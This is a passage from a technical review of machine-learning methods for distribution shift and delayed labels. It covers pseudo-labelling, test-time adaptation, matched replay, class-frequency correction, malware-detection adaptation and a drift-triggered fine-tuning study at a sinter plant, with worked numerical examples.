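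Suppose 10% of users are inactive and half of these leave, while 5% of the active users leave. The fault then records half of the active users as inactive, so 55% of users now have zero recorded activity. A density-ratio correction assumes that half of these will leave, as before, but only 13% will, because most of them are active users with missing records. If a model predicts departure for every user with zero recorded activity, its precision would fall from 50% to 13%, while the correction would still estimate 50%. P(y|x) has changed for the inputs that the model receives, even though the users have not changed.

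Leest and colleagues tested this with real subscription data and simulated changes. They compared density-ratio weighting with optimal transport, which pairs current inputs with labelled reference inputs and copies their labels. Optimal transport suits faults that change the recorded inputs but not the outcomes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Assume no change | Density-ratio weighting | Optimal transport |
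|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the type of change it assumes, but did worse than assuming no change in the other two cases. The input distribution alone does not show which method to use, so Leest and colleagues also use information that data pipelines already keep. This information can show which records failed to match, how old a stored summary was, or which software version produced a value.

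Their method reproduces each known fault on the labelled reference data. If 60% of ages are missing now, for example, it deletes ages from the reference data until the same share is missing, then fills the gaps the same way the live system does. It then reweights the reference examples to match the current population, using only variables that the faults have not affected, runs the model on the altered data, and scores the predictions against the known labels. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, it repeats the test with that fault repaired.

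On 12 benchmark datasets with simulated missing data, the combined method's estimates of the F1 score had an average error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for density-ratio weighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. On the subscription data, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points, respectively. On loan defaults, however, the combined method did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 3.4 points against 2.9. These experiments assumed that the operator had already identified the faults correctly. When there were four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as the researchers left more of the faults unidentified.

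A 12-week simulation on the subscription data shows how the method might be used, and that a large fault in the data is not necessarily a large problem for the model. The labels arrived after 37 days, and the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, the system failed to match many users to their profiles, but repairing this would have helped little. Correcting a mapping of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, replacing an outdated summary of users' activity would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have caught fewer of the users who left.

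The method failed in week 8, when the model's performance fell sharply but the estimate did not. The share of users leaving had nearly doubled in a week. The simulated faults did not cause the fall, and Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Concept drift may explain it, in which case an operator could have found out only by waiting for the labels or obtaining some early.

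## Learning from unlabelled inputs while labels are pending

Sometimes an operator needs the true labels to tell whether a model still works, and they may take weeks to arrive. Until then, the model can learn something from the pending inputs. Because these inputs have no labels yet, every method that uses them has to assume something about how inputs and labels are related.

| Method | Use of the pending inputs | Main assumption |
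|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | train on the model's own predictions for them | most of those predictions are right |
| Test-time adaptation | make the model more confident about them | the model still leans towards the right class |
| Matched replay | train on old labelled examples that resemble them | P(y\|x) is unchanged and similar old examples exist |
| Class-frequency correction | estimate how common each class now is | inputs within each class look the same as before |

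### Pseudo-labels

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Predict the label of each pending input.
2. Discard predictions with confidence below a threshold.
3. Train on the remaining predictions as if they were true labels, together with old labelled examples.
4. When a true label arrives, use it instead of the pseudo-label.

Learning from unlabelled inputs can work well when the classes stay apart and move slowly. Suppose a model assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. The averages are 0 and 4, so the boundary is at 2. Both classes then move up by 1 a week. By week 3 their averages are 3 and 7, and an unchanged model puts even a typical input from the lower class in the upper class.

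A model that recalculates the averages each week from its pseudo-labels makes no mistakes. In week 1 the classes are at 1 and 5, the old boundary still separates them, and the new boundary is 3. The same happens every week after that. This is concept drift, because the correct label for an input of 3 has changed, but pseudo-labels can track it because the inputs move visibly and in small steps. If both classes had jumped by 3 at once, the model would have assigned every lower-class input to the upper class and had no inputs from which to recalculate the lower class's average.

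Pseudo-labels do harm when inputs that look alike have different labels. Suppose 900 of the short-term lender's 1,000 returning customers repaid, so the model predicts repayment for all of them. It then trains on 1,000 pending loans to returning customers, all with the pseudo-label "repaid". The repayment rate in its training data rises from 90% to 95% (1,900 out of 2,000) without any new information about these customers. If a recession has cut the true rate to 60%, the update has moved the estimate the wrong way. A confidence threshold of 80% would not have prevented this, because the model's predicted probability of repayment was 90%. Using that probability as a "soft" label would have left the estimate at 90%, which does no harm but adds no information.

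Some methods try to repair the damage from wrong pseudo-labels, but only after the label delay, when the true labels arrive. *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. Rollback methods move the model back towards an earlier state when a pseudo-label turns out to be wrong, which can also erase useful learning since then. Correction methods use pseudo-labels only near the centre of each class, then train on synthetic examples around any errors.

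### Test-time adaptation by entropy minimisation

Test-time adaptation usually tries to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. For a batch of n inputs, the quantity to minimise is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here pᵢ is the list of class probabilities for input i. After each batch, the method adjusts the network slightly to lower L, often changing only a few parameters, and then predicts the next batch. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) gives the usual reason for expecting this to help, which is that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts.

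The two-class case shows what such a step does. Let z be the model's score and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of the upper class. Then dH/dp = log((1−p)/p) = −z and dp/dz = p(1−p), so

dH/dz = −z p(1−p)

Lowering the entropy therefore raises positive scores and lowers negative ones. It pushes every prediction away from the boundary, whichever class is correct.

Any benefit comes from parameters that many inputs share. Suppose the score is z = x + b, where b starts at 0, and the two classes are at −2 and 2. If a shift adds 1 to every input, the classes move to −1 and 3. The input at −1 then pulls b down with a strength of 0.197, and the input at 3 pulls it up with a strength of 0.136. So b falls until it reaches −1, where the two pulls balance and the boundary is again halfway between the classes.

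If the shift adds 2.5 instead, the classes move to 0.5 and 4.5. Both scores are positive, so the updates from both inputs increase b. The model already misclassifies the lower class, and each step makes it more confident that everything belongs to the upper class. Many methods update only on low-entropy inputs, but here the most confident input also moves b in the wrong direction.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) describe model collapse, in which errors build up until the model predicts only a few classes for all inputs.

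### Matched replay and importance weighting

Matched replay avoids guessing labels. It trains on old examples, whose labels are known, but chooses ones that resemble the pending inputs. The idea comes from importance weighting, which the previous section used to estimate accuracy. As before, p and q are the old and current distributions of the inputs, and f is the model. The expected loss on current data is

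E_new[loss] = Σₓ q(x) Σ_y P(y|x) loss(y, f(x))

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

E_new[loss] = Σₓ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · Σ_y P(y|x) loss(y, f(x)) = E_old[w(x) loss]

with w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A model that minimises the weighted loss on old examples therefore minimises the expected loss on current ones.

The method works only if P(y|x) is unchanged, because the formula uses the same P(y|x) for old and current data. The old and current inputs must also overlap, because the ratio is undefined where p(x) is zero.

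Suppose the true output is the square of the input, but the model can fit only a straight line. Inputs of 2 used to be rare and are now common.

| Input | True output | Old share | Current share | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 10% | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

Weighting cuts the mean squared error on the current mix of inputs from 0.49 to 0.19, but it worsens the prediction for inputs of 0, which have become rare. A model that could fit a curve would get all three outputs right with or without weights. Importance weighting therefore helps most when a model cannot fit all the data, either because it is too simple or because it is trained for only a few steps.

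Instead of multiplying each loss by a weight, a system can draw old examples with probabilities proportional to their weights. The version of matched replay that Botos and colleagues proposed, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, approximates this:

1. Predict the class of each input in the newest unlabelled batch.
2. Find the stored examples whose true label is that class.
3. Compare their features with those of the new input, using cosine similarity. The features come from the network's last layer before the classifier.
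4. Draw a stored example with probability proportional to its similarity.
5. Train on the drawn examples and their true labels.

If three stored examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the method draws them with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. It saves each example's features when the model first makes a prediction for that example, so it does not have to reprocess the whole memory after each update. The saved features gradually go out of date, but the search takes very little compute.

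Similarity is only a rough substitute for the density ratio because it doesn't account for how common each kind of example is in the memory. Suppose the memory holds 100 examples with a similarity of 0.9 and 900 with a similarity of 0.3. Matched replay draws from the closer group only 90/(90 + 270) = 25% of the time. If all the pending inputs resemble that group, exact importance weighting would draw from it every time, so matched replay would move the training data only part of the way towards the current mix.

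The method also depends on the model's predictions, since a wrong prediction makes it replay examples of the wrong class. Those examples still have correct labels, so the mistake distorts the mix of training data but should do less damage than a wrong pseudo-label.

### Correction for class frequencies

Under label shift, the operator can work out the new class frequencies from the model's predictions, as in the clinic example. Suppose a factory's model flags batches that it expects to fail inspection. In the labelled history, it flagged 80% of faulty batches and 20% of sound ones. It now flags 38% of all batches. If π is the current share of faulty batches, then

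0.80π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.38

so 0.60π = 0.18 and π = 30%. In general,

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The operator can then correct the model's probabilities for the new frequencies without retraining. Suppose 10% of batches were faulty when the factory trained the model, 30% are faulty now, and the model gives a batch a 40% chance of being faulty. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of new to old frequency gives 0.40 × (0.30/0.10) = 1.20 for faulty and 0.60 × (0.70/0.90) = 0.47 for not faulty. Dividing 1.20 by the total, 1.67, gives a corrected chance of 72%.

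Retraining with weights is the alternative. If P(x|y) has not changed, the argument for importance weighting works with the roles of input and label exchanged:

E_new[loss] = E_old[v(y) loss], where v(y) = P_new(y)/P_old(y)

Each old faulty batch then gets a weight of 3 and each sound one a weight of 0.78.

The estimate is precise only if the model separates the classes reasonably well. With 1,000 pending batches, the 30% estimate has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way because of random variation in the flagged share. If the model flagged 55% of faulty batches and 45% of sound ones, the margin would be about 31 points.

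More batches do not help if the inputs within a class have changed, as with the clinic's faulty thermometer. The estimate is then biased, and the correction can make the probabilities worse.

Late labels can also bias estimates of the true and false positive rates. Prati and de Faria simulated a stream in which positive labels took 60 steps to arrive and negative labels took five. The true positive rate was 71.1%, but the estimate from the labels that had arrived was 85.9%. If the false positive rate were 20% and 30% of inputs were positive, using the higher figure would give an estimate of only 23% positive.

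With more than two classes, the operator needs the full confusion matrix. Treating the problem as one class against the rest can fail, because the mix of classes within "the rest" can change. In one of Prati and de Faria's tests on network attacks, a change in the mix of attack types lowered the specificity for normal traffic from 0.955 to 0.880, even though the model had not become worse at recognising any particular attack.

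### The 2023 comparison at equal compute

Botos and colleagues compared all of these methods except class-frequency correction in 2023, using four image streams in chronological order:

- CLOC: 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014, where the model predicts which of 712 places each one shows
- CGLM: 430,000 photographs of landmarks in 10,788 classes
- FMoW: satellite images from 2002 to 2017, where the model predicts land use
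- Yearbook: 33,431 portraits from American high schools between 1930 and 2013, where the model predicts whether the student is male or female

The experiments used delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps. Each step brought 128 images, or 64 for the CGLM dataset, so the longest delay left up to 12,800 images waiting for labels. The baseline ignored these images and trained a ResNet18 network on the newest labelled batch plus a random batch of older labelled examples.

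Within each stream, all methods had the same compute per step, measured in backward passes (the calculations that work out how to change the network). Pseudo-labels double the number of images in each update, so a model that uses them gets half as many updates. Test-time adaptation replaced the last ordinary update of each step. The researchers tried four versions of it and reported the best.

Delay alone reduced accuracy substantially. On CLOC, the baseline's accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps, and a delay of 10 steps was enough to cause about half of that drop. On CGLM, a delay of 10 steps reduced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and increasing the delay to 100 steps reduced it by only another 1.5.

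The next table shows how much of this loss each method recovered at delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps. A negative figure means the method did worse than ignoring the pending images.

| Stream | Matched replay | Pseudo-labels or self-supervised learning | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33%, 19%, 16% | −27%, −2%, −7% | −87%, −44%, −36% |
| CGLM | 100%, 93%, 87% | −29%, −27%, −23% | −77%, −67%, −62% |
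| Yearbook | 1%, 0%, 0% | little difference | 4%, 11%, 11% |

The middle column gives the better of two approaches. Self-supervised learning trains the network on a task that needs no labels, such as recognising that two altered images are copies of the same original. On FMoW, matched replay helped at every delay, and with a delay of 10 steps it beat the baseline that received labels immediately. Test-time adaptation again did worse than the baseline.

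### Why the results differed between streams

Matched replay did best on CGLM, where its two conditions plausibly hold. A landmark photographed last year is still the same landmark, and the memory is likely to contain earlier photographs of it.

Many photographs in CLOC contain no clue to where they were taken. Botos and colleagues show examples such as close-ups of flowers and pictures of social gatherings. Photographs from the same place also tend to arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well by predicting places that have been common in the last few minutes. A label delay removes this advantage, and comparing images cannot restore it.

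Yearbook violates the assumption that P(y|x) is unchanged, at least for a model that relies on hairstyle. In the 1970s, many more male students had long hair or afros, and accuracy fell at the same time. If the model classifies a long-haired boy as a girl, matched replay selects old portraits of girls, which cannot correct the mistake. The delays were also extreme relative to the length of the stream. Ten steps corresponded to about three years and 100 steps to 34 years, so at the longest delay a model that started in 1938 received no labels until 1972.

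Some of matched replay's gain on CGLM may come from training less on the newest labelled batch, which was already out of date. The baseline spent much of its training on this batch. Replacing it with matched examples raised accuracy by 8.5 points at a delay of 10 and 9.1 points at 100, but replacing it with random old examples also produced a significant gain. A team considering matched replay should therefore compare it with random replay, which is even simpler.

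Self-supervised learning failed largely because of the compute it needs. In a separate test on the first tenth of CLOC, Botos and colleagues gave each method the same number of updates instead of the same compute. When they increased the updates per step from one to five, the baseline's accuracy rose from 7.0% to 7.5%, while that of the best self-supervised methods rose from 7.7% to 9.6%. The pending images contained useful information, but extracting it took about twice the compute. A plant that makes one prediction every two hours has ample time for the extra computation, so the ranking at equal compute may not apply to it.

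Botos and colleagues attribute their test-time adaptation results to the method's assumptions not being met. The method assumes a fully trained model and plenty of unlabelled data from one stable new distribution. In their experiments, the model was still learning, and the distribution changed after every few images.

Delay also reduces accuracy on data other than images. Zhong and colleagues tested average delays from 50 to 2,000 steps on such data, both fixed and random, and found that accuracy generally fell as the delay grew. On two real streams, some methods lost nearly 20 percentage points.

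### Safeguards against collapse

Research on test-time adaptation since 2023 has concentrated on keeping it stable over long periods. A simple safeguard is to restore the original model at regular intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. This removes accumulated errors, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since the last reset, and it happens whether or not the model's performance has degraded.

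Lim and colleagues reset the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated. They average the model's scores over a batch, convert the averages into class probabilities p̂, and calculate

C = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

With ten classes, C is −2.30 when the averaged predictions are spread evenly and 0 when they fall entirely on one class. If C rises above its running average, the method resets part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The further C is above the average, the more layers the method resets. A penalty then pulls important parameters back towards values that worked on earlier data.

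On one difficult benchmark, which applies slowly changing distortions to photographs, C had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, and Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best previous method. The safeguard needs no labels, so a label delay does not weaken it. However, a real burst of one class would also make the predictions more concentrated, so streams like CLOC could trigger unnecessary resets.

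Another safeguard is to obtain a few true labels during deployment. Huzaifa and colleagues developed a method that obtains the label of one image in at most half of all 64-image batches. It chooses batches in which more predictions than usual are confident, on the theory that a label helps most when the model is adapting steadily. From each chosen batch, it takes the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. On ImageNet-K, a benchmark of naturally shifted images, its error was 57.2%. Four earlier methods that used labels or a teacher model in every batch had errors between 58.0% and 59.2%.

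These labels have to arrive quickly, because the method uses each one in the update for the batch it came from. An annotator can label a photograph within seconds, but nobody can say today whether a new loan will be repaid next month. Sparse labels are therefore a poor safeguard when the outcome has not happened yet, although they work well when labelling is merely expensive.

These results do not overturn the 2023 comparison. Both studies mainly compare adaptation methods with one another, whereas Botos and colleagues compared them with a model that kept learning from late labels. Resets would probably not have changed the earlier result, because Botos and colleagues adapted a fresh copy of the model at each step and then discarded it. Errors from adaptation could not accumulate, but a single adaptation step still made predictions worse.

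Adaptation also takes time, which matters when predictions are urgent. *Tempora* (2026) identifies three ways this can cancel the benefit: the system misses batches while it is adapting, its predictions arrive too late to be useful, or the adaptation itself does harm. *Training on the Future* (2026) examines a further problem with forecasting models, which is that a careless test can let them adapt to outcomes that have not happened yet.

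### Pseudo-labels in stable regions

The evidence for pseudo-labels has improved more since 2023, chiefly because newer methods are selective about which ones they use. Zhong and colleagues try to use them only in regions of the input space that have not changed. For a region containing n_A older and n_B newer inputs, they compare the two average positions, c_A and c_B:

Δ = [n_A n_B/(n_A + n_B)] (c_A − c_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c_A − c_B)

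where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in the region. If nothing has changed, Δ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. Let χ² be its critical value. With K classes, the method accepts a pseudo-label only if its estimated probability is at least

θ = K^(Δ/χ² − 1)

With two classes, one variable, and 50 older and 50 newer inputs, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the older and newer averages gives Δ = 25 × 0.09 = 2.25. This is below the critical value of 3.84 at the 5% level, so θ is 0.75. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations gives Δ = 4.0, which is above the critical value, so the method rejects every pseudo-label in the region. When true labels arrive, the method trains twice on labels from stable regions and once on the rest.

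The stability test uses only inputs, so it cannot detect a change in the labelling rule if the input distribution stays the same. Zhong and colleagues' validation includes such a case, a synthetic stream called SEA. Its features are always uniform between 0 and 10, and the label depends on whether the sum of two of them is below a threshold. Moving the threshold from 7 to 9 changes the correct label for 16% of inputs. Calling every input stable would therefore be right 84% of the time, while the method's judgements were right only about 80% of the time.

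Even so, the full method improved average accuracy across 33 streams, using a delay of 1,000 steps and an adaptive random forest:

| Streams | Wait for labels | Selective pseudo-labels | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 synthetic | 83.5% | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| 11 real | 62.0% | 63.2% | 78.9% |

The gains were statistically significant but small, recovering about 18% of the loss from delay on the synthetic streams and 7% on the real ones. Nearly all of the gain on the real streams came from the pseudo-labels, since accuracy without them was almost the same as for waiting for labels. Two rollback methods, which use pseudo-labels without such a filter, averaged only 59.0% and 59.8% accuracy on the real streams, although this partly reflects their different underlying models.

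Gradual shifts were harder, because old and new patterns coexist for a while and a region can look stable when it is not. Tree-based models were affected most, because a wrong pseudo-label can cause a split in the wrong place that the tree cannot later undo, whereas further training can correct a neural network.

### Malware as a case for pseudo-labels

Malware detection suits pseudo-labels better than most applications. Analysts are slow to label new files, unlabelled files are plentiful, and a security company can retrain once a month instead of after every batch. Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, use the labelled files from earlier months and the unlabelled files from the latest month to build a classifier for the next month. Their method has three stages:

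1. Convert each program's bytes into a small greyscale image. Train a network on labelled and unlabelled images together, so that it learns features that predict the labels but do not reveal which period a file comes from.
2. Use this network to give the new files pseudo-labels. Discard those with low confidence and those whose features are far from the rest of their predicted class.
3. Train a new classifier on the old labels and the remaining pseudo-labels. The best version uses each program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which its instructions can run.

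This method changes the features before it assigns any labels, which simple pseudo-labelling does not do. It also checks both the model's confidence and the file's distance from other files in the class, so a confident prediction for an unusual file does not automatically enter the training data.

Li and Bertino tested the method on Windows files from March to December 2024. Each month's files included 81 to 126 malware families, and 27% to 50% of those families had not appeared the month before. The method improved accuracy by up to 12.6% and the F1 score by up to 11.1% over a model that did not adapt. Both scores stayed within 4% of those of a model trained with true labels for the new files. The method did about as well as an earlier one that had 300 true labels from the new period.

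Across three datasets, filtering improved the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by an average of 14% while keeping more than 55% of the unlabelled files. The final stage added another 4% to 5% over the first network alone.

This result is much better than the one Botos and colleagues got with pseudo-labels, but the conditions were easier. The method retrained in large batches without a strict limit on compute, and it had a month of new files to learn from instead of a few hundred images. It also assumed that the classes stayed the same. On a dataset where some classes had very few files, it did worse than a method that used a few true labels. Li and Bertino found that it worked best with at least 244 new files per class.

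The filter cannot catch every mistake. If a new malware family closely imitates harmless software, the network may label it harmless with high confidence and place it near harmless files. It would then pass both checks, and the next classifier would learn to label the family harmless.

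## Fine-tuning before inference when a shift is detected

Most methods in the previous section update the model whether or not anything has changed. A system can instead compare recent inputs with older ones and fine-tune the model before its next prediction only if the two sets differ enough. Zhao and colleagues' sinter study is a detailed recent example. Their method, Drift-Aware Multi-Scale Dynamic Learning (DA-MSDL), combines an MMD detector with a form of matched replay.

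### The DA-MSDL algorithm

The model predicts the finished sinter's total iron, iron oxide (FeO), silica (SiO₂) and lime (CaO) content, and its basicity. A convolutional network processes data from the last 12 production cycles in two branches, one for brief fluctuations and one for longer trends. The network design comes from *Auto-Configured Networks for Multi-Scale Multi-Output Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026), which used an evolutionary search to balance accuracy against network size. DA-MSDL adds a short memory that blends an average summary of the last four cycles into the current features.

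For each new cycle, the system does the following:

1. Form the current window from the five newest cycles, including the one that needs a prediction.
2. Compute the biased squared MMD between this window and the reference window, which holds the five cycles that were current at the last shift-triggered update.
3. Grade the score by three fixed thresholds.
4. If the score reaches the lowest threshold, assemble at least 300 labelled training examples.
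5. Fine-tune the part of the network that the grade allows, then make the current window the new reference.
6. Predict the current cycle.

| Squared MMD | Grade | What the system updates | Learning-rate factor | Maximum passes over the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | no shift | nothing | – | – |
| 0.05 to 0.12 | mild | output layers (the "head") | 0.10 | 30 |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | moderate | head, fusion layer and upper convolutional layers | 0.15 | 40 |
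| 0.20 or more | severe | whole network | 0.25 | 50 |

The system waits at least three cycles between updates and grades its first three alarms no higher than mild. The training loss adds three terms to the ordinary prediction error. They penalise errors in the predicted change from one cycle to the next, in how that change itself changes, and in the amount of variation over eight cycles. The weights on these terms rise with the alarm's severity grade.

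A separate update runs when the detector finds no shift. As late labels arrive, the system measures the mean absolute error over a window and smooths it, giving the latest value a weight of 0.6. If the smoothed error exceeds 0.10 for two steps in a row, the system retrains the head. This update may run often, because the reported errors on the five targets average 0.126, which is above the threshold if both figures use the same units.

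### Where the labels come from

The detector needs no labels, but the fine-tuning does. The system adds examples in this order until it has 300:

1. cycles in the current window whose labels have arrived
2. old labelled cycles from windows whose squared MMD from the current window is below 0.05, taken from a store of up to 800 cycles
3. copies of these examples, resampled at different time scales
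4. copies with random noise added to their features

The current window could supply only four labels even if labels were just one cycle late. It could supply one with the eight-hour delay assumed earlier, and none with a delay of ten hours or more. At least 296 of the 300 examples are therefore old cycles or altered copies.

The noisy copies add little. The noise's standard deviation is only 1% of each feature's, so each copy is almost a duplicate of the original, with the same label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, had already used Gaussian noise this way to narrow the gap between old training data and new inputs after an alarm. They cut a leading forecasting model's mean squared error by a third. Noise can make a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but it adds no information about how today's ore behaves.

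The system is also likely to have the fewest real examples when it makes its largest updates. To fill the set with old cycles, about three-eighths of a full store would have to come from windows resembling the current one. That may happen after a return to a familiar ore blend. After a severe shift to an unfamiliar blend, few windows would qualify, so the system would retrain the whole network mainly on altered copies of a few cycles.

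### When the update helps and when it does harm

A toy model illustrates each case. It predicts ŷ = x + b, where x is a sensor reading and a mild update can change only b. The true rule is y = 1.2x. Nearly all the training cycles had x = 5 and y = 6, so b = 1. A few had x = 10 and y = 12.

Now the plant moves to x = 10, and the model predicts 11. The detector raises an alarm, the system retrieves the old cycles with x = 10, and training on them raises b to 2. If the shift is a pure covariate shift, the true value is 12, so the update cuts the error from 1 to 0. The drawback is that the model would now predict 7 instead of 6 if the plant went back to x = 5.

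Suppose instead that the plant reached x = 10 by switching to a new ore, for which the true value is 10. The inputs are the same as before, so the system retrieves the same examples and makes the same update. The prediction rises from 11 to 12, and the error grows from 1 to 2. Holding back part of the training set would not reveal the mistake. DA-MSDL holds back 10% to 15% of it to decide when to stop training, but those examples also follow the old rule, and the updated model fits them perfectly.

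In this example, the update helps if the new true value is above 11.5, the midpoint between the original prediction and the old labels. Fine-tuning can therefore still help under some concept drift, as long as the old labels are closer to the new true values than the unchanged model's predictions are.

The harmful update also keeps the detector from flagging the shift again. The window with x = 10 becomes the new reference, so later windows look normal and the stale rule stays in place. With an eight-hour delay, the first label for the new ore arrives four cycles after the switch, and the error-driven update then runs only if the error stays high for two steps.

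If only the relationship between inputs and labels changes, the input detector never triggers an update. In the mental-health simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but no input monitor gave a reliable signal.

### Are the thresholds high enough?

With five cycles per window, the biased MMD can be well above zero without any shift. Its expected value is (2/5)(1 − κ), where κ is the mean similarity of two independent inputs. DA-MSDL sets the bandwidth to σ = √(C/2) for C features. If the features are independent and normal with standard deviation s, then

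κ = (1 + 4s²/C)^(−C/2)

which is close to exp(−2s²) when C is large. The average score with no shift therefore depends heavily on the features' scale:

| Standard deviation of each feature | Average score with no shift | Grade of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | no shift |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | mild |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | moderate |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | severe |

If the features had unit variance, the system would retrain the whole network in response to ordinary variation. Zhao and colleagues scale the plant's inputs to between 0 and 1, so a standard deviation near 0.2 is plausible. But the network transforms those inputs before the test, and they do not report the spread of the resulting features.

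Correlation between successive cycles raises the score further, because the cycles within a window resemble one another more than they resemble those in a distant window. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring cycles, the average score for two widely separated windows is about 0.13, so a typical pair would count as a moderate shift. The retrieval step uses the same measure with a limit of 0.05. Badly scaled features would therefore cause false alarms on most windows and leave few old windows similar enough to reuse.

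Before deployment, a plant could compare pairs of the 300 separate five-cycle windows in the first 1,500 cycles to see how often ordinary production exceeds each threshold. *Modyn* (2023), a system for managing model retraining, tests fixed MMD thresholds of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, as well as an automatic rule that triggers when the latest score is in the top 5% of the previous 15. This rule adapts to any scale, but it will occasionally trigger when nothing has changed.

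### Results at the sinter plant

The data cover about seven months of production, or 2,283 two-hour cycles. Zhao and colleagues trained on the first 1,500 and ran the model online on the rest, about 65 days of production, with 30 random seeds. They compared DA-MSDL with five other models:

- a Transformer, which uses attention to relate distant time steps
- Ventingformer, which combines attention with convolutions and was designed for sintering
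- an LSTM, a recurrent network
- GRU-PLS, which combines a recurrent network with partial least squares regression
- OB-ISSID, an online method that fits a state-space model to the process

The Transformer came closest. In the table, R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the target's variance, so always predicting the test period's average would score 0. MAPE is the mean absolute error as a percentage of the true value.

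| Target | DA-MSDL, R² | Transformer, R² | DA-MSDL, MAPE | Transformer, MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total iron | −0.26 | −2.88 | 0.32% | 0.62% |
| FeO | 0.08 | −0.40 | 2.68% | 3.47% |
| SiO₂ | 0.66 | −1.19 | 1.03% | 3.15% |
| CaO | 0.47 | −0.29 | 1.09% | 1.93% |
| Basicity | 0.21 | −2.93 | 0.78% | 2.07% |
| Mean | 0.23 | −1.54 | 1.18% | 2.25% |

DA-MSDL was clearly better on every target, but its predictions were useful mainly for silica and lime. For total iron, it was less accurate than always predicting the test average. Its percentage error for iron is tiny only because the iron content hardly varies. The published figures imply a mean of about 56 and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

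The paper's overall MSE and MAE do not match the averages of its per-target figures. DA-MSDL's five MSEs average 0.044, but its overall MSE is 0.77. That is almost exactly 1 − R², with R² at 0.23, so the overall row probably gives errors divided by each target's variance. This also fits the Transformer, OB-ISSID and GRU-PLS, but not the LSTM, whose overall MSE is 115 while 1 − R² is about 9. R² and MAPE are therefore safer for comparing the models.

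Zhao and colleagues also shuffled the cycles to remove most of the drift. DA-MSDL's normalised squared error fell from 0.77 in the original order to 0.24. Drift probably explains much of the difference, but shuffling also makes the task easier because the training data then includes cycles from just before and after each test cycle.

DA-MSDL again did best on public data from a wastewater treatment plant, with the same settings. Its normalised squared error was 0.77, against 0.95 for the LSTM and 4.34 for the Transformer. This is some evidence that the design works outside sintering, although it left about three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

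### What the trigger adds

These results do not show that detecting shifts improved the predictions, because DA-MSDL also differs from the other models in its network, memory, training loss and access to newer labels. The static version of its own network is a fairer comparison. It was about as accurate as DA-MSDL at first, but its error rose as the drift accumulated, so updating evidently helped.

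In the ablations, the system was nearly as accurate as the full version when it made only shift-triggered updates, and clearly worse when it made only error-driven ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the response to detected shifts is the main source of robustness. But shift-triggered updates can change the whole network and train on 300 selected examples, while error-driven updates change only the head, so the gap may come from the size of the update rather than its timing. Removing the memory or the network's encoding of time also made the system much less accurate.

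A version that made the same updates at fixed intervals would separate these effects. If the detector raised an alarm at every opportunity, DA-MSDL would also update on a fixed schedule, every three cycles, or six hours. The main text reports neither a scheduled version nor the length of the laboratory delay, so the trigger's own contribution is unknown. Another useful baseline would be a forecast that repeats the latest laboratory result, since it needs no model.

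Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) compared triggered updates with scheduled ones in *AdaptLSTM*. Their model forecasts the load on Alibaba's computers four minutes ahead. With the trigger, it makes one small update when its recent average error exceeds its average error on validation data, so the trigger depends on outcomes, not inputs. They added artificial shifts to a machine dataset and a container dataset and measured the mean absolute error over 301 steps. The schedule made 37 updates, while the trigger made 36 to 42 on the machine data and about 31 to 60 on the container data.

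| Data and shift | No updates | Every 8 steps | Triggered | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, gradual | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| Machines, sudden | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Machines, recurring | 0.174 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.165 |
| Machines, mixed | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| Containers, gradual | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Containers, sudden | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
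| Containers, recurring | 0.096 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Containers, mixed | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

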